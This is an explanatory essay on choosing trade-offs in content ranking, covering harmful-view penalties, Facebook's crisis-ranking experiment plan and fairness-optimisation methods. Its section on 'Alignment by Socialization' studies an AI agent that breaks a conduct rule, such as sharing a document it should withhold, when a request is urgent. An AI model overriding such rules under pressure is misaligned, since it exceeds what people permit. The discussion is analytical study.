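The platform is willing to lose up to 0.1% of sessions for each harmful view avoided per 10,000. To decide how far to raise the penalty, it has to look at how many sessions each increase loses per harmful view avoided. The average across all increases would be misleading, because the first increase loses few sessions for each harmful view avoided, which makes later increases look better than they are.

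| Increase in penalty | Sessions lost per harmful view avoided in A | Sessions lost per harmful view avoided in B |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| From 1 to 2 | 0.20% | 0.02% |
| From 2 to 4 | 2.25% | 0.225% |

The platform stops at a penalty of 1 in country A and 2 in country B. It gives a harmful view the same weight in both countries, but the settings differ because the same percentage cut avoids ten times as many harmful views in B.

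Using the wrong penalty also causes a larger net loss in B than in A. If the platform tested only in A and used a penalty of 1 everywhere, B would have ten more harmful views per 10,000 than with its own penalty. At the platform's exchange rate, avoiding those views is worth 1% of sessions and reduces sessions by 0.2%, so the net loss is equivalent to 0.8% of sessions. Using B's penalty in A would cause a net loss equivalent to only 0.1% of sessions.

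The platform can use the same figures to choose a new penalty when conditions change. No penalty is worthwhile below 5 harmful views per 10,000. A penalty of 1 is best from 5 to 20, a penalty of 2 from 20 to 225, and a penalty of 4 above 225. If violence broke out in country A and harmful views rose from 10 to 50, the platform could move to a penalty of 2 without waiting for another experiment. It would still need to check that the percentage effects had not changed, because its classifier might miss new slogans or rumours.

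Other ways of choosing from the front give different answers:

| Rule | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Give up 0.1% of sessions per harmful view avoided | 1 | 2 |
| Stop at the sharpest bend in the front | 2 | 2 |
| Use the strongest penalty that loses at most 0.5% of sessions | 2 | 2 |
| Use the weakest penalty that leaves at most 75 harmful views | 0 | 2 |
| Use the weakest penalty that leaves at most 50 harmful views | 0 | None |

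The sharpest bend in the trade-off front is at a penalty of 2, because the next step gives up about 11 times as much of the other objective per harmful view avoided. Choosing the sharpest bend ignores how much harm there is, so it selects the same penalty in both countries. Setting a limit on harmful views takes the amount of harm into account, but a team that sets the limit before seeing the front may choose one that no penalty can meet. In B, even the strongest penalty leaves 66 harmful views per 10,000.

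### Facebook's plan for at-risk countries

Facebook faced a similar problem in countries where it thought online posts might lead to violence. An internal post, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a plan to test three ranking changes for use in a crisis:

- slowing down posts that were spreading quickly through reshares
- demoting posts that had passed through at least two reshares
- removing the downstream MSI term, which rewarded expected comments and shares further along the chain, for all posts

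Facebook had already removed that term for civic and health posts, but the classifier it used to find civic posts missed many of them in at-risk countries. The team therefore wanted changes that worked without judging individual posts. A setting that was good enough where classifiers worked well could be too narrow elsewhere.

The test was to last a month and cover 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. Besides inflammatory content and misinformation, the team planned to track "essential content", sessions and MSI to see whether the changes also reduced useful information.

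A commenter asked whether the evidence linking long chains of reshares to misinformation came only from the US. A colleague cited some analysis from India and Indonesia, and said that demoting posts with long reshare chains had reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. The new experiment was meant to provide firmer evidence, but the post describes only the plan and gives no results.

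The team wanted to know which change "or combination of levers" worked best, but the plan had only one group for each change and one for the control. Without groups that combined changes, the team could not measure interactions, although all three changes acted on reshares and might have overlapped heavily. Splitting the same 4% of users into eight groups of 0.5% would have covered every combination. The team could also have estimated the average effect of each change more precisely, by comparing 2% of users with 2% instead of 1% with 1%.

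### Should values enter before the search or after it?

The platform in the two-country example had an exchange rate between its objectives before it ran the test. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, distinguishes stating priorities before the search, as the platform did, from first finding many Pareto-optimal options and then choosing among them. She suggests that stating priorities first makes sense when requirements are clear, and that seeing the options helps when people cannot say precisely what they want. The bend may be a useful starting point for people with no stated preference, because moving away from it means a large loss on at least one objective.

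Champion's main argument is about a separate choice, whether priorities should steer the search itself. A search can aim for one trade-off, for example by using weights or a constraint, or it can improve all the objectives without ranking them. She argues that both kinds of search reliably find Pareto-optimal models. In one comparison she cites, of models that predict people's incomes, the unsteered method did better on parts of the Pareto front for fairness between men and women, while the steered method did better on parts of the front for fairness between racial groups.

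A steered search is quicker if a team needs only one model. An unsteered search maps the whole front more efficiently and can update it as new data arrive. It can also give people more precise control, because a denser set of options is more likely to include the trade-off they want.

Mapping the whole front can be wasteful, however. Freitas (2024), in *The Case for Hybrid Multi-Objective Optimisation in High-Stakes Machine Learning Applications*, points out that people are often interested in only one region of it. For example, they may not want the smallest possible model if its accuracy is very low. He also argues that people find it much easier to rank objectives than to justify weights such as 0.8 and 0.2.

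When objectives are ranked by importance with a tolerance, the less important objective affects the choice only if the difference between two models on the more important one is within the tolerance. In Freitas's example, accuracy comes before fairness and the tolerance is 0.01. A model with an accuracy of 0.69 and a fairness score of 0.85 ranks above one with 0.70 and 0.80, because their accuracies differ by only 0.01.

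Comparing models in pairs can produce a cycle. Suppose a third model has an accuracy of 0.68 and a fairness score of 0.90. It beats the 0.69 model on fairness, and the 0.69 model beats the 0.70 model on fairness, but the 0.70 model beats the 0.68 model on accuracy. The winner then depends on the order of the comparisons. A team can avoid this by keeping only the models within 0.01 of the highest accuracy and choosing the fairest of those, which here is the 0.69 model.

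The human-in-the-loop method from Robertson and colleagues first searches for models that do well on accuracy and several measures of fairness, without weighting these objectives. People then examine where the measures conflict and what harm that might cause before they set weights and select a model.

Robertson and colleagues illustrate this with real data on law school applicants and two invented stakeholders: a university that wants high academic standards and its diversity committee, which wants to reduce inequality. They first agree to weight accuracy and equal acceptance rates at 0.5 each. They then see from the front that equal acceptance rates conflict with treating similar individuals alike. A model chosen for equal rates accepts more unqualified Black applicants. If those students struggle, the data used to train later models could reinforce the prejudice that the committee wants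 to overcome. The stakeholders therefore change the weights to 0.5 for accuracy, 0.2 for equal acceptance rates and 0.3 for similar treatment of individuals.

The example shows why people may need to see the options before they can state their preferences. It doesn't show that real stakeholders would agree so easily, or that the revised weights would improve decisions. The weights depend on the units of the measures, so the two sides would do better to debate how many applicants each model accepts and rejects.

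Choosing after the Pareto front is known also has a political drawback, because people who can see which option benefits them can invent a principle to justify it. A team can reduce this risk by agreeing on its non-negotiable requirements beforehand and leaving only the softer preferences until later.

### Learning the trade-off in each situation

A platform can run separate experiments in two countries, but an AI agent faces too many situations for anyone to set each trade-off by hand. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies an agent that learns these trade-offs from experience. In the paper's model, the agent either completes a task or follows a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant asked to share a document can send it or withhold it.

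Many copies of the agent face the same situation in each round, and people then reward one of the two actions. Copies that took the rewarded action multiply, and the others disappear. Suppose people reward sending the document 80% of the time. If every copy always sends it, the whole population dies out the first time people reward withholding it. If p is how often people reward the task and f is the share of copies that choose it, the population's long-run growth rate is a constant plus

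p × log f + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

This is highest when f equals p, so in the best population 80% of copies send the document. In a situation where people never reward the task, the best share is zero.

An agent with fixed weights cannot follow this rule everywhere. Its probability of choosing the task depends on

task weight × task stakes − conduct weight × conduct stakes

If the task has any positive weight, a sufficiently urgent request overrides the rule, even where people never reward breaking it. In a simulation of 144 situations, Brennan and colleagues found that the best fixed weights were 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct. At conduct stakes of 2.5, where people never reward the task, these weights give the following results.

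| Task stakes | Probability of breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 97% |

Giving the task no weight would remove the effect of urgency, but the agent would then choose the task at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it.

The learning agent instead keeps a separate count for each situation. In the simplest version, after n rounds in a situation, k of which rewarded the task, it chooses the task with probability

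(1 + k) / (2 + n)

This formula does not include the stakes, so a more urgent request cannot make a violation more likely. But in every new situation, the probability of a violation starts at 50%. If people never reward the task in that situation, the probability is still 9% after 9 rounds and 1% after 100.

On average, the learning agent needed about 1,260 rounds, or roughly nine per situation, to do better than the best fixed weights. After 20,000 rounds, it fell short of the best possible growth rate by 0.005, compared with 0.074 for the fixed weights. In the long run, doubling the number of situations of each kind doubles the expected shortfall after a given number of rounds, so learning takes longer when the world is divided into finer contexts.

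The agent can also unlearn a rule. If it learned the rule over 100 rounds and is then rewarded only for the task, most copies choose the task after another 100 rounds. But if someone checks one copy per round, the first violation is more likely than not to appear within 12 rounds. For cases in which one violation could end a deployment, Brennan and colleagues consider a fixed prohibition. It prevents all violations, but if it is mistaken, the agent cannot correct it through experience.

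The result about large stakes is a strong argument against enforcing an absolute rule with a weight alone. The advantage of learning is less general, because the simulated people abruptly stop rewarding the task when the conduct stakes reach 2, and fixed weights cannot reproduce that boundary. If people's judgements followed fixed weights, the right weights would be optimal from the start and learning would only be a disadvantage. On the other hand, the fixed weights were fitted to the simulated people's true preferences, which a real designer would not know. The agent learns what people reward, which may differ from what is good for them.

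A feed has fewer contexts than an agent, but learning about each one may require an experiment on millions of people. Estimates for small countries can use evidence from other countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a penalty reduces sessions by 0.2% in the average country and that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across countries. A test in a small country finds a reduction of 0.6%, with a standard error of 0.3 points. A standard weighted average gives the local result a weight of 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.1, so the best estimate for that country is a reduction of 0.24%. But this method works only when the contexts are similar. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the same ranker could reduce time spent on Facebook and increase time spent on X.

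### Noise, short tests and adapting creators

Real estimates are uncertain, unlike the figures in the two-country example. Suppose the estimated loss of sessions from raising the penalty from 1 to 2 has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, so the true loss is probably between 0 and 0.4%. In country B, that is at most 0.04% of sessions for each harmful view avoided, so the increase is still worthwhile. In country A, it could be as much as 0.4%, so the test cannot show whether the increase is worth the lost sessions. Even this precision requires about two million users in each group if the standard deviation of sessions per user equals the average.

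The best of many noisy results also overestimates the benefit of the setting that produced it. If ten settings are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1 points, the highest result will be about 0.15 points too high on average. Testing the chosen setting again on new users removes this bias.

A short test can get the direction of an effect wrong as well as its size, as with YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos. To see whether sessions recover, a platform can keep a small group of users on the old setting for a year or more after a launch. This would not show how creators respond, because they adapt to the feed that most people see. If creators learned to disguise harmful posts and the reduction in harmful views halved, a penalty of 1 would only just be worthwhile in country A, while a penalty of 2 would still be best in country B.

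No experiment can settle who should set the exchange rate between sessions and harmful views. Suppose a sales team would give up 0.01% of sessions to avoid one harmful view per 10,000, and a safety team would give up 0.3%. The sales team would choose no penalty in country A and a penalty of 1 in country B, while the safety team would choose 2 in A and 4 in B. In country B, the sales team's penalty would avoid 20 harmful views per 10,000 and the safety team's would avoid 34. The platform loses the sessions, but users and their neighbours bear most of the harm, so a platform that sets the rate alone has a reason to set it low.
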